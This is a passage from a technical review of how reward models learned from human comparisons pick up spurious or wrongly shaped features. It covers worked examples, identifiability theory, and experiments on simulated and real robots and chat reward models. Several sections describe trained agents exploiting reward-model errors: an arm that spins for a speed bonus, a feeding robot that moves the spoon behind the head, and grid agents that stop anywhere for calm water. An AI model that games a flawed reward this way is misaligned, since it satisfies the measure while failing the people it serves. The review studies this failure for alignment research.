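$$\hat r = w_1 \cdot \text{size} + w_2 \cdot \text{colour}.$$

In every training pair, the large red box scores $w_1 + w_2$ and the small blue box scores 0, so the comparisons give information only about the sum of the weights, not about each weight separately. Suppose training stops when the sum is 4, which by the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% probability of choosing the large red box. If the colours are then swapped, the large box scores $w_1 - w_2$ more than the small one.

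| Weights (size, colour) | Probability of the large box, training colours | Probability of the large box, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 98% | 98% |
| (2, 2) | 98% | 50% |
| (0, 4) | 98% | 2% |

The three rewards have the same loss on the training pairs and on any held-out pairs of the same kind. The fitting procedure determines which one is learned. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much its feature differs between the two boxes. If both weights start at zero and both features run from 0 to 1, the weights grow equally and end at (2, 2).

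Now suppose the software records red as 2 instead of 1. The colour weight grows twice as fast as the size weight, and each unit of it adds twice as much to the score. When the lead in training pairs reaches 4, the weights are 0.8 and 1.6, because $0.8 + 2 \times 1.6 = 4$. With swapped colours, the large box's lead is $0.8 - 2 \times 1.6 = -2.4$, so the model gives it a probability of only 8%. A change of units that does not matter to the person who chose the boxes has made the reward model favour the wrong box. Putting all features on the same scale would remove this bias but only bring the weights back to (2, 2).

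Hwang and colleagues simulated the example with two cubes and four tasks. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training. They gave an ordinary reward model either camera images or a list of measurements that included the cubes' sizes and colours. The table shows how often the model ordered pairs correctly after they swapped the colours.

| Task | Accuracy from measurements | Accuracy from images |
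|---|---|---|
| Pick up the larger cube | 54% | 17% |
| Push it | 99% | 61% |
| Place it in a bin | 83% | 46% |
| Pull it | 87% | 5% |

Size and colour were perfectly correlated in all eight cases, yet the results ranged from almost always right to almost always wrong. Other details, such as the form of the input, can therefore determine the result even when the correlation is perfect. The lower accuracy with images may mean that the network could extract colour from pixels more easily than size. But the image experiments also used fewer comparisons and longer clips, so the form of the input may not be the only cause.

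### The right feature in the wrong form

Removing colour from the input would solve the box problem, but it would not help when the reward model uses a causal feature incorrectly. Suppose a fingertip moves along a line towards a target, and let $g$ be its position minus the target's, so that $g$ is negative on the left and positive on the right. The true reward is $-|g|$, the negative of the distance to the target. If the fingertip approaches from the left in every recording, $g$ is never positive, and $-|g|$ equals $g$ throughout. A reward model that has learned $\hat r = g$ makes the same predictions as the true reward on every recorded pair. For example, when $g = -3$ is compared with $g = -1$, both rewards give an 88% chance that the closer position is preferred.

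To the right of the target, the true and learned rewards slope in opposite directions. In a comparison between resting on the target and overshooting it by 2, the true reward gives an 88% chance that the target is preferred, while the learned reward gives 12%. An agent trained on the learned reward will go past the target and keep going. Tien and colleagues found this fault in a simulated feeding robot, and removing the nuisance features did not fix it.

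A reward model can also give two causal features the wrong relative weights. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on chatbot answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and trained reward models on pairs of answers labelled by this formula. The training sets differed in how strongly the two scores correlated. They then tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set and on pairs with a negative correlation.

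| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the training correlation rose, ordinary test accuracy fell by less than 2 points, while accuracy on the negatively correlated pairs fell by almost 7. Those pairs were harder even for the model trained without any correlation, perhaps because each answer is better in one respect and worse in the other, so their rewards differ little. The training correlation therefore explains only the further decline. The natural correlation across the whole collection is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary practice.

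### How policy training enlarges a small error

A learned reward that is wrong only in rare situations can still cause harm, because a policy in training does not sample situations at random. The learned reward is the true reward plus the model's error, and the policy moves towards whatever raises that total. When the true reward is hard to improve further, or the error is easier to raise, training pushes the agent towards situations where the model gives too high a score.

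Take the Reacher arm from earlier and ignore the penalty on forces, so that the true reward is minus the gap to the target. Suppose the fitted reward also contains a small bonus for speed:

$$\hat r = -\text{gap} + 0.1 \cdot \text{speed}.$$

Suppose the gaps in the recordings are spread evenly from 0 to 4 and the speeds evenly from 0 to 2, independently of each other. The bonus is then at most 0.2, so it reverses the order of two moments only when their gaps are almost equal. The model orders about 98% of random pairs correctly.

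If the arm could never move faster than 2, the bonus could lower its true reward by at most 0.2 per step. But if it can spin at a speed of 50, spinning at the greatest distance from the target scores $-4 + 5 = 1$, while resting on the target scores 0. The agent will prefer to spin, although the true reward is $-4$ for spinning and 0 for resting. No held-out recording would have exposed the problem, because none contains a speed above 2.

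Tien and colleagues measured the same effect with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences which cannot change the best policy. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and at most 1. One learned reward was 0.233 from the true reward on the situations in the recordings but 0.598 on the situations that arose during policy training. With a larger network, the learned reward was closer to the true reward on the recordings, at 0.210, but farther from it during policy training, at 0.707.

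### What comparisons can determine in principle

More generally, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, $\hat r = w \cdot \phi$, a comparison depends only on $w \cdot \Delta\phi$, where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two options' features. Changing the weights doesn't affect the fit if all these products stay the same. In the box data, for example, adding 1 to the size weight and subtracting 1 from the colour weight leaves the fit unchanged. Comparisons between large blue and small red boxes would distinguish between these weights. If people choose the large box 98% of the time in those comparisons too, then $w_1 + w_2 = 4$ and $w_1 - w_2 = 4$, so the weights must be (4, 0).

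Skalse and colleagues asked what would remain undetermined about the reward if people compared every possible pair often enough to reveal the exact probability of each choice. The answer depends on what people compare and on whether their choices are noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

| Comparisons | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices between clips of any length | The reward for events that cannot happen in the environment |
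| Noisy choices between whole episodes | The reward for events that no episode can reach, and *potential shaping* |
| Perfectly consistent choices between clips | The reward for impossible events, the overall scale, and in some environments more than the scale |

Potential shaping adds a bonus when an agent enters a situation and subtracts it when the agent leaves, adjusted for any discounting of later rewards. This changes the reward at individual steps but not which policy is best, so it is acceptable when training an agent for the same environment.

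Not knowing how much better one outcome is than another matters more when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a person consistently chooses outcome C over B and B over A. If A is worth 0, B is worth 1 and C is worth 1.5, an even gamble between A and C is worth 0.75, so the agent should take B. If C is worth 10, the gamble is worth 5 and the agent should take it. Both sets of values fit the person's choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that choices between gambles would determine the values up to an overall scale.

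These results show that comparisons can in principle identify the reward, but the proofs assume unlimited data, and a few thousand comparisons between existing recordings fall far short of that. The first row of the table also matters when a robot moves from a simulator to a kitchen. If cups cannot break in the simulator, no comparison made there can show how bad a broken cup is.

Nobody can compare every possible text either. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore ask when a reward model can predict choices between answers that nobody has judged. They give four assumptions that together are enough:

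- *Consistency*: the recorded label is the choice that the person would make about that pair.
- *Unconfoundedness*: nothing unrecorded influences both the pairs a person sees and the person's preferences.
- *Latent sufficiency*: the reward depends only on a limited set of underlying features, such as truthfulness and length.
- *Latent positivity*: every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the data.

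Under these assumptions, the expected choice on a new pair equals the average choice on recorded pairs with the same features. Positivity often fails. For example, complete answers tend to be long, so answers that are both complete and brief are rare. The box data would satisfy positivity if size were specified in advance as the only relevant feature. A learner that has to infer this must also consider colour, and the data lack the combination of large and blue.

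Kobalczyk and van der Schaar demonstrated such a gap with two groups of simulated raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. When each group saw only its own type of prompt, three reward model designs all had just under 55% accuracy on the opposite combinations of group and prompt type, although each model had information about which standard to apply. Accuracy rose as the groups' prompts overlapped more.

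### Why training picks up the cue

Identifiability theory describes what unlimited data could reveal. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the effect of training with the usual loss on a given set of comparisons. The paper studies Direct Preference Optimization, which skips the reward model, but its analysis also covers ordinary reward models. It assumes that scores are weighted sums of features and that differences in score stay small.

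Let $d_c$ and $d_s$ be the differences between the preferred and the rejected option in one causal and one spurious feature. Write $m_c$ and $m_s$ for their averages, and $q_{cc}$, $q_{ss}$ and $q_{cs}$ for the averages of $d_c^2$, $d_s^2$ and $d_c d_s$. For a reward model, the fitted weight on the spurious feature is then

$$w_s = \frac{2\,(q_{cc}\, m_s - q_{cs}\, m_c)}{q_{cc}\, q_{ss} - q_{cs}^2}.$$

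Two terms in the numerator can make the learned reward rely on the spurious feature. The first is nonzero when preferred options have more of that feature on average, so that $m_s$ is not zero. The second is nonzero when the spurious and causal differences are correlated, so that $q_{cs}$ is not zero and the causal feature affects the spurious weight. Suppose $q_{cc} = q_{ss} = 1$ and $m_c = 0.2$. With $m_s = 0.2$ and no correlation, $w_s$ is 0.4, as large as the causal weight. With $m_s = 0$ and $q_{cs} = 0.5$, $w_s$ is about −0.27, so even a feature that does not favour the preferred option on average receives a weight.

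Moya and colleagues prove that either source "generically" produces a nonzero weight, that is, except where the two terms cancel. In an important case, the terms do cancel, at least approximately: when the spurious feature has no connection with people's choices except through the cause. In the example, they cancel if $m_s = 0.1$ and $q_{cs} = 0.5$, because the preferred options then have more of the spurious feature by exactly the amount that its correlation with the cause would predict.

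More generally, with unlimited data and complete training, the spurious weight is zero if choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model can represent the true reward, and no two features are perfectly correlated. This is a standard property of the loss, and it agrees with Skalse and colleagues' results. Moya and colleagues simulated labels that depended only on causal features. The spurious weight rose above the value their formula predicts, then gradually fell, but was still too high after 15,000 training steps.

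Whether the reliance is permanent depends on its source. If a hidden cause or a bias in the labels connects the spurious feature to people's choices even when the visible causes stay the same, the best fit keeps using that feature. Otherwise the reliance is temporary in principle, though it may outlast training. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the same research, claims that spurious weights remain even with unlimited data and labels that perfectly match true value, but to reach that conclusion it assumes that training changes the weights only a little.

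### Would enough varied data solve the problem?

In theory, more varied comparisons would often solve the problem, but extra pairs of large red and small blue boxes only determine the sum of the weights on size and colour more precisely, not how to divide it between them. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) formalise this by splitting a model's shortfall in new conditions into a part that comes from having too few examples, which shrinks as the data grow, and a part that comes from the difference between training and use, which stays. In *Selective Tie Learning*, they therefore look for additional pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features.

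Several experiments fit this account. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better* reports that increasing a small neural network's training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs left its accuracy at about 25% when the spurious correlation was reversed. When Hwang and colleagues raised the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000, their baseline methods improved only marginally.

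Tien and colleagues' results are more mixed. When the number of comparisons increased from 780 to 52,326, the success rate rose from 4% to 10% on Reacher and from 6% to 60% on feeding. Agents trained on the true reward succeeded 83% and 99% of the time, respectively. On Half-Cheetah, the model misidentified the reward only with the smallest dataset. The true reward there depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model received as an input. The datasets also differed less in variety than in number of comparisons. The researchers compared every possible pair from 40 trajectories in the small set and 324 in the large one, so the large set had 67 times as many comparisons but only about eight times as much behaviour.

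Even if the data include a few informative pairs, they may affect the learned reward slowly. In the box example, with both features running from 0 to 1, suppose 5% of pairs show a large blue box beside a small red one. A reward based on colour alone still gets 95% of pairs right, so its accuracy looks excellent. If 5% of all labels are also wrong at random, the correct reward scores 95% and the colour-only reward about 90%, so the difference looks even smaller.

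Without such mistakes, gradient descent from zero moves towards the correct reward. When the model gives the large box a 98% chance in ordinary pairs, it gives it about 75% in the rare ones. Reaching 98% in the rare pairs takes 19 times as much training, because they are 19 times rarer. If red counts as 2, the model's estimate for the rare pairs falls to about 25% before it recovers. A designer who stops when held-out accuracy looks good may therefore stop too early.

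The variety needed depends on the form of the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of 20 yes-or-no features, 20 suitably chosen kinds of pair can determine all the weights. If the features can interact in any way, there are more than a million combinations to cover. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that their assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, so a learner may need less variety, particularly if it has data from several settings.

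Varying the comparisons cannot make up for a feature the model doesn't receive, or for judges who consistently mistake appearance for quality. A reader of the post on tie training gives the example of labels that record how good an answer looks at a glance. If these impressions correlate with real quality at 0.8, they still predict the labels best, so the model will learn them.

The most useful comparisons are those for which plausible rewards give different answers, but a designer may not know beforehand which comparisons these are. For example, until the Reacher arm has learned to spin, nobody has a reason to record it spinning at a speed of 50 and ask whether that is better than touching the target.

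## Controlled experiments on simulated robots

Tien and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments on causal confusion in learned rewards. They knew the true rewards of their simulated robots, so they could compare a policy trained on the reward model with one trained on the true reward. They varied each suspected cause of failure separately, including the reward model's inputs, its size and the errors in its labels. Other researchers have since introduced known correlations into simpler environments and looked for causal confusion in larger models and real robots.

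### The tasks and the recordings

The experiments centre on three tasks. Reacher uses the two-jointed arm described earlier. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoon carrying pieces of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot arm uses a tool to scratch a spot on a patient's arm. The true rewards of the two care tasks combine the distance to the target, the size of the robot's actions, success at the task, and a term for how the robot treats the patient. This last term covers things such as the force the robot applies and food that hits the patient.

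The reward model received a list of numbers at every step. Some of them affect the true reward and some do not.

| Task | Causal inputs | Nuisance inputs | Examples of nuisance inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 5 | 8 | Joint angles and speeds, position of the target |
| Feeding | 19 | 21 | Tilt of the spoon, robot's joint angles, position of the patient's head |
| Itch Scratching | 19 | 23 | Tilt of the tool, robot's joint angles, position of the patient's elbow |

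The researchers trained an expert on the true reward, then made it act at random 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the time to produce behaviour of varied quality. They recorded 40, 120 or 324 trajectories and compared every possible pair, which gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. A program used the true reward to label each pair without error. For testing, the researchers compared all 1,770 pairs from 60 further trajectories.

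The reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, which gave it about 10,000 adjustable parameters on Reacher. Each policy trained for a million steps, and the results are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

### Accurate reward models and failed policies

With 52,326 comparisons, the reward models ordered between 93% and 98% of the test pairs correctly. The policies trained on them mostly failed.

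| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Model's score for the policy trained on it | Model's score for the policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns rule out the possibility that the reward was good and reinforcement learning failed to maximise it. On Reacher, the reward model gave the bad policy 45.0 and the good one only 3.4. If policy training had been at fault, the bad policy would have had the lower score. A better learning algorithm would have searched for policies that scored above 45.0, which would not include the good one. This comparison covers only two policies, and a third could be both good and higher-scoring. But nothing in the learned reward steers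 training towards the good policy that the researchers already had.

The test accuracies are less impressive than they look. The labels contained no mistakes, so the true reward would have ordered all 1,770 pairs correctly, but the Reacher model got about 60 wrong. Many of the pairs were also easy. If the test trajectories were spread evenly over the six levels of randomness, about 85% of the pairs compared trajectories from different levels, and almost any sign of clumsy movement would have helped to order them. However, imperfect accuracy does not fully explain the poor policies, because some of Tien and colleagues' models produced them despite exceeding 99% accuracy.

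*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) helps explain this with a proof that a low enough expected test error guarantees a policy close to the best possible, but that for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions on which the policy can still be bad. So no accuracy threshold, such as 97% or 99%, guarantees that a reward model is safe to use regardless of which recordings it was trained on.

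More comparisons raised test accuracy on all three tasks. On Reacher, going from the smallest to the largest dataset raised the policy's success rate from 4% to 10% but lowered its average true reward from −13.3 to −42.7. The policy trained on the true reward earned −5.6. Reacher's reward also subtracts the squared forces, so an arm that hits the target slightly more often can still earn a much lower reward if it uses large forces.

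A supplementary test on Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land softly, gave a similar result. With the largest dataset, the reward model had 94.3% test accuracy, but the policy trained on it earned −747, compared with 179 for the policy trained on the true reward. Only one input, the craft's speed of rotation, was a nuisance feature. However, the true reward depends on how much the craft's situation has improved since the previous step, and the researchers' list of inputs does not include the previous situation. The policy's poor performance may therefore be partly due to a missing cause of the reward.

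### What the robots did

The Reacher arm folded itself up and spun, even though the reward model reliably scored recordings of a folded arm below recordings of an arm on the target. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings, so the reward model learned a bonus for speed, which had the effect shown in the earlier worked example.

The feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth to behind the head. Nearly all the recorded attempts had approached from the front, which led the model to make the error explained earlier, using the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. The model correctly scored spilling the food below feeding the patient, but scored a spoon behind the head above both.

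The scratching robot kept its tool near the itch and turned the last section of its arm in circles. The reward model had learned a spurious reward for moving two of the robot's joints, and it failed in the same way to distinguish signed difference from distance. It had correctly scored one kind of flailing below real scratching, but the policy found another kind that the model scored higher.

In all three cases, the reward model could distinguish a typical success from a typical failure, but the policies learned behaviour that was neither and that nobody had recorded.

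### Removing the nuisance features

Tien and colleagues tested whether irrelevant inputs, such as joint speed, harm the reward model by removing them. On Reacher, removing all of these nuisance features drastically improved the policy. When they removed the features in stages, performance declined almost linearly with the number left in. This is the study's clearest evidence that irrelevant inputs cause harm, because only the inputs changed while the behaviour and labels stayed the same.

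Test accuracy was also slightly higher without the nuisance features, so the comparisons contained some evidence against the spurious cues, but the network had not fully used that evidence.

In Feeding, removing the nuisance features did not help because the model's main error involved a causal feature, the signed difference between spoon and mouth. Deleting that feature would have left the robot without the information it needed most. Removing nuisance features therefore tests for only one cause of misidentification. If a policy still fails afterwards, it may have learned the wrong function of the right inputs.

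The researchers knew which inputs were irrelevant because they had the formula for the true reward. In practice, someone who uses comparisons because they cannot write the reward may not be able to identify the irrelevant inputs with confidence, although they could often rule out obvious ones, such as the colour of the floor.

### Larger reward models

A larger network can represent more complicated rewards, including correct ones, but it can also fit more accidental patterns in the recordings. An early version of the work, *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), reported that learned rewards were highly sensitive to increases in capacity. The results in the full paper are more mixed. With the largest dataset, performance on Feeding improved steadily as the reward model grew, while performance on Reacher improved at first and then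 fell below that of the smallest network. With the smallest datasets, larger networks did worse and held-out accuracy tended to fall, as one would expect from ordinary overfitting.

The gain on Feeding may have been large. In a separate experiment on hidden features, a reward model with access to all the causes produced a policy that fed the patient in 97.3% of attempts, compared with 60.3% in the main results. The paper does not explain the gap, but the better model was probably the larger one, because the paper reports the same value for how far its policy strayed from the recordings as it does for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units. If so, the failure on Feeding was partly due to using a small network, and the results for Reacher and Itch Scratching are stronger evidence of misidentification.

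### Four kinds of imperfect judge

For the experiments on noise, the researchers replaced the error-free program with four others, each with a single weakness:

- The *stochastic* judge chooses with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry formula, so it sometimes picks the worse of two similar trajectories.
- The *myopic* judge gives more weight to what happened recently. Each step counts 1% less than the one after it, so a reward received 100 steps before the end counts only 37% as much as one at the end.
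- The *skipping* judge refuses to compare two trajectories if both are below a certain standard.
- The *mistaken* judge reverses 10% of its answers at random.

Reward models trained on noisy answers from the stochastic and skipping judges had test accuracy at least as high as the model trained on perfect answers, yet their policies were far worse. In one comparison, a model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than one with 98.5% that was trained on less data.

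The stochastic judge's result is surprising because the judge mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. With unlimited data, this kind of noise should even be useful in theory, since Skalse and colleagues proved that it reveals how large the differences in reward are. Here, the judge answered each question only once, about a small set of trajectories. Giving the model more of the stochastic judge's answers appeared to make the results worse, although the proportion of wrong labels hardly changed. On Feeding, noise and nuisance features together caused a large loss of performance.

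The skipping judge leaves gaps in the preference data rather than adding wrong answers to it. Without comparisons between bad attempts and worse ones, the reward model has little basis for guiding a policy that starts out bad.

Other evidence suggests that learned rewards can be less fragile than this. In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, error rates of 5–10% did little harm in most games. Their agents kept receiving new labels during training, whereas Tien and colleagues froze the reward model before policy training began, so errors exposed during it could not be corrected.

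### Causes the model could not see

People often judge a robot by things its sensors don't register. To simulate this, the researchers hid information about the food from the feeding robot's reward model, while the labels still depended on that information.

| Reward used in policy training | Information about the food | Average true reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Available to the reward model | 126.1 | 97.3% |
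| Learned | Hidden from the reward model | −120.8 | 4.0% |
| True | Hidden from the policy | 128.9 | 99.0% |

The robot with the uninformed reward model brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The model's inputs included the distance between spoon and mouth, so it gave that distance too much weight. It also learned spurious weights on a joint angle and two parts of the action.

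The last row shows that the robot does not need to see the food to do the task. A policy trained on the true reward learned to hold the spoon level without seeing the food, because the reward penalised it whenever food fell. The reward model could not supply this penalty, since its input is the same whether food falls or stays on the spoon. A designer might therefore give the reward model more information than the policy, for example from extra cameras used only during training.

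### A motion too complex to infer

In the Itch Scratching task, the robot did not learn to scratch even when the researchers supplied more data, larger networks, perfect labels and all the causal inputs, and removed the nuisance features.

The true reward counts a movement as a scratch only if three conditions hold: the tool touches the target, the point of contact has moved by more than a minimum distance since the previous contact, and the force stays below a maximum. The reward model received all the necessary quantities, including those from the previous step, but each matters only in combination with the others. For example, the tool's position affects this part of the reward only while the tool is touching the skin. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network instead learned simpler patterns that involve a few variables and hold throughout a trajectory.

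The researchers then added an input called "scratched" that indicated whether the robot had just performed the motion correctly, and performance rose sharply. The model could in theory have calculated this indicator from its other inputs, so the experiment shows that having the information is not enough if the model has to discover a complicated rule for using it.

This remedy adds an input, whereas the spinning arm improved when the researchers removed inputs. It is also less helpful than it sounds, because to supply a "scratched" indicator, someone has to write a program that recognises scratching, which is the hardest part of writing the reward.

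### An exception: Half-Cheetah

The results were different for Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner whose true reward is almost entirely its forward speed. The policy trained on the true reward earned a reward of 3,447 and succeeded 86% of the time.

| Comparisons | Validation accuracy | Model's score for the policy trained on it | Model's score for the policy trained on the true reward | True reward of the policy trained on the model | Success |
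|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 97.1% | 1,608 | 1,101 | 1,627 | 39.7% |
| 7,140 | 99.3% | 684 | 676 | 2,968 | 64.7% |
| 52,326 | 99.7% | 191 | 816 | 1,237 | 33.0% |

With 780 comparisons, the reward model scored the mediocre policy trained with it above the good one, as on the other tasks. With 7,140, it scored the two about equally, and the policy trained with it earned 86% of the possible reward. With 52,326, it scored the good policy clearly higher, so more data had largely aligned the learned reward with the true one.

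Yet the policy trained on this best reward was the worst of the three. Tien and colleagues attribute this to a failure of reinforcement learning and expect that more training with better settings would fix it, though they did not test this. Their check on the two scores is necessary because success rates alone would suggest that the largest dataset produced the most misleading reward.

Even on Half-Cheetah, the result depends on how the recordings were made. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) collected comparisons online, from an agent that was training on the reward model at the same time. They then froze the reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch, as Ibarz and colleagues had done on Atari. They learned ten reward models per setting and trained five new agents on each.

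The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed but varied how long the first agent practised between rounds. With more practice, the first agent did better and the new agents did worse. After eight million steps of practice in total, most of the clips showed good running, whereas after one million they covered the whole range of quality. A new agent starts out running badly, and the researchers suggest that a reward model fitted mostly to good running could not guide its improvement. Tien and colleagues' mixture of expert and random actions avoids this shortage of bad running, which may be one reason their Half-Cheetah rewards turned out well.

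In a second experiment by McKinney and colleagues, agents in a small grid world had to stay in one of two rooms. The first agents seldom left the correct room, so the comparisons provided little information about the other room. A single reward network sometimes gave high scores to places there. Some of the new agents did substantially better than the first ones, but almost as many did substantially worse. Averaging five networks removed these failures, although it made almost no difference to the first agents. More practice did not significantly increase the failures in such grid worlds, so the Half-Cheetah finding may not apply everywhere.

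### When a wrong reward does no harm

A faulty reward does not always produce a bad policy. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied agents that learn only from recorded behaviour. They replaced the true rewards in a range of standard datasets with zero or another constant. In many of these datasets, the resulting policies did about as well as those trained on the true rewards, or better.

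This seems to happen because offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour, so good recordings produce a good policy whatever the reward. Shin and colleagues found that the reward mattered when the recordings varied widely in quality or came from several tasks. A policy's success is therefore weak evidence that its reward model is right, and misidentification is most dangerous when the agent is free to explore, as Tien and colleagues' agents were.

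Despite the spinning arm, agents can learn Reacher from comparisons. It was one of the eight robot tasks on which Christiano and colleagues' agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, with only 700 human comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used short clips and an ensemble, and collected comparisons throughout training. Their study differs from Tien and colleagues' in too many ways to attribute its success to any one difference. Collecting new comparisons may not be enough by itself, because a preliminary online trial by Tien and colleagues still ended in misidentification.

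### Planted correlations in a grid world

The robot tasks contain dozens of unintended correlations. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) instead built tasks around a known cue. Their benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, consists of six small grid worlds in which an agent has to reach a cell, approach a door or fetch a key.

In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves and becomes calm when the agent stops. A skilled agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, so in good recordings calm water coincides with reaching the goal. An agent that learns to value calm water can get it by stopping anywhere. The training and test worlds are identical, and the correlation fails to hold only because the new policy behaves differently from the recorded ones, as with the spinning arm.

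The other three tasks change the environment instead. In training, the goal has its usual position or colour 90% of the time, and in testing it can have any position or colour. This resembles CoinRun, except that here the reward model can learn the wrong goal before any policy has been trained using its rewards.

| Task | What the agent must do | Cue that accompanies success in training | Standard method's return (mean ± standard deviation) |
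|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reach the goal cell | Calm water | 12.9 ± 8.2 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Reach the goal while obstacles appear | Calm water | 7.2 ± 6.6 |
| Lava | Reach the goal through a gap in a row of lava | Calm water | 8.7 ± 12.8 |
| Lava-Position | Reach the goal through a gap in a row of lava | Goal in its usual cell | 3.5 ± 1.3 |
| Go to Door | Stand next to the right door | Right door in the upper wall | 1.6 ± 0.3 |
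| Fetch | Pick up the key | Yellow colour | 10.6 ± 2.9 |

The recordings came from an almost random policy, an intermediate one and an expert, but Chen and colleagues limited low-scoring recordings to 10% of the data. They reasoned that real datasets contain few failures because failures are expensive. The standard method received 300 comparisons on the four easier tasks and 600 on Lava-Position and Go to Door.

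The standard deviations are large because, with the same task and method, some of the five runs learned the true goal and others learned the planted cue. In a separate set of 25 runs of the standard method, six failed, which the researchers defined as an average return of 10 or less. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe. Tien and colleagues' averages each rest on only three runs, so their 60.3% success on Feeding could come from three mediocre policies, or from two good ones and a complete failure.

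Low returns can also mean that a task is hard. That probably isn't the explanation on Lava, because a remedy described later reached a return of 17.7 with the same number of comparisons. On Go to Door every method did badly, so the experiment can't distinguish confusion from difficulty.

The standard method still failed in some runs with 900 comparisons, and its results became about as consistent as the remedy's only with 1,500. The datasets contained some recordings that separated the spurious cue from the goal, so this improvement fits the idea that rare examples can slowly correct reliance on such a cue.

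### Limits of the evidence, and later tests

Tien and colleagues' largest dataset has 52,326 comparisons but contains little information for its size. The comparisons are all between the same 324 trajectories, and because the labels were consistent, they could give only the order of those trajectories from worst to best. Specifying that order takes about 2,240 bits, or 0.04 bits per comparison. The smallest dataset contains at most 159 bits, so 67 times as many comparisons gave at most 14 times as much information. Using new clips for each of the 52,326 comparisons could have provided far more information, and the experiments do not show that a reward model trained on that much varied data would misidentify the reward.

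Adding random actions to an expert's behaviour is an artificial way to produce mistakes, so the researchers also tried recordings from policies at different stages of training. On Reacher, the artificial recordings gave results similar to or better than these.

Hwang and colleagues' tasks with large and small cubes provide independent support, again with artificial labels and three seeds. As described earlier, their reward models did well on ordinary pairs but often badly when the colours were swapped. Using images, a model trained only on pulling ranked 5% of the colour-swapped pulling pairs correctly, while a model trained on all four tasks ranked 59% of them correctly. The larger cube was red in two of the tasks and blue in the other two, so colour no longer predicted the choice overall. With just two tasks of opposite colours, accuracy on picking remained at 17%. The model received a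 description of the task, so it could have learned to favour red for one task and blue for the other.

None of these experiments used human labels. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) comes closer, comparing three recent robot reward models with people's rankings of real robot videos. The models' rankings matched people's on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52–62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, where guessing would give 50%. In one example, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three models still gave it high scores, apparently because the lid was moving towards the table. However, the makers of these models relied mostly on successful recordings and indirect signs of progress, not on people's comparisons. Tian and colleagues also trained no policies on the scores, so their study shows errors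 in the rewards but not how an agent trained on them would behave.

The closest test on real hardware is *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, November 2026), which used Robometer, a reward model with about four billion parameters that learned partly from comparisons between robot recordings. The researchers started with a policy that already had some skill and trained a robot arm to remove a lid, pour from a cup and stack cups. On stacking, the original policy succeeded in 45% of 20 attempts, and the policy trained with Robometer's reward succeeded in 5%. Robometer predicted that the task was about half complete before the robot had moved a single cup, and the researchers attribute this to the cups that were already stacked in the scene. Training made the policy worse even though the reward also included a person's label of each episode as a success or failure.

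This is good evidence that size and broad training do not remove the problem. It is weaker evidence that the stacked cups were the cue, because the researchers inferred this from example predictions and did not report repeating the training without the cups. On the other two tasks, Robometer's reward did not cause a comparable collapse.

The same study measured whether offline tests of a reward model predict how well its policy will do. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, the policy's success had a correlation of 0.40 with the reward model's score for ranking whole trajectories and 0.24 with its score for recognising successes. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the original Robometer stood out on stacking, where it scored poorly offline and its policy nearly always failed. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues had tested this reward model on attempts by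 two other robot policies, whose behaviour differed from the recordings used to adapt the reward models. Tien and colleagues' test pairs came from the same mixture of expert and random actions as their training pairs, and the results on them did not indicate that the policy would fail.

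## Spurious cues in large pretrained reward models

Robometer failed at cup stacking despite its size and varied training data. Reward models for chat assistants start with even broader knowledge, because developers build them from language models already trained on vast amounts of text. These language models can often recognise a correct answer before they are trained on any comparisons, whereas Tien and colleagues trained their small networks from scratch. This knowledge helps, but tests published in 2026 showed that current reward models still respond to length, confidence and agreement with the user even when these don't improve the answer.

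### How a cue comes to predict approval

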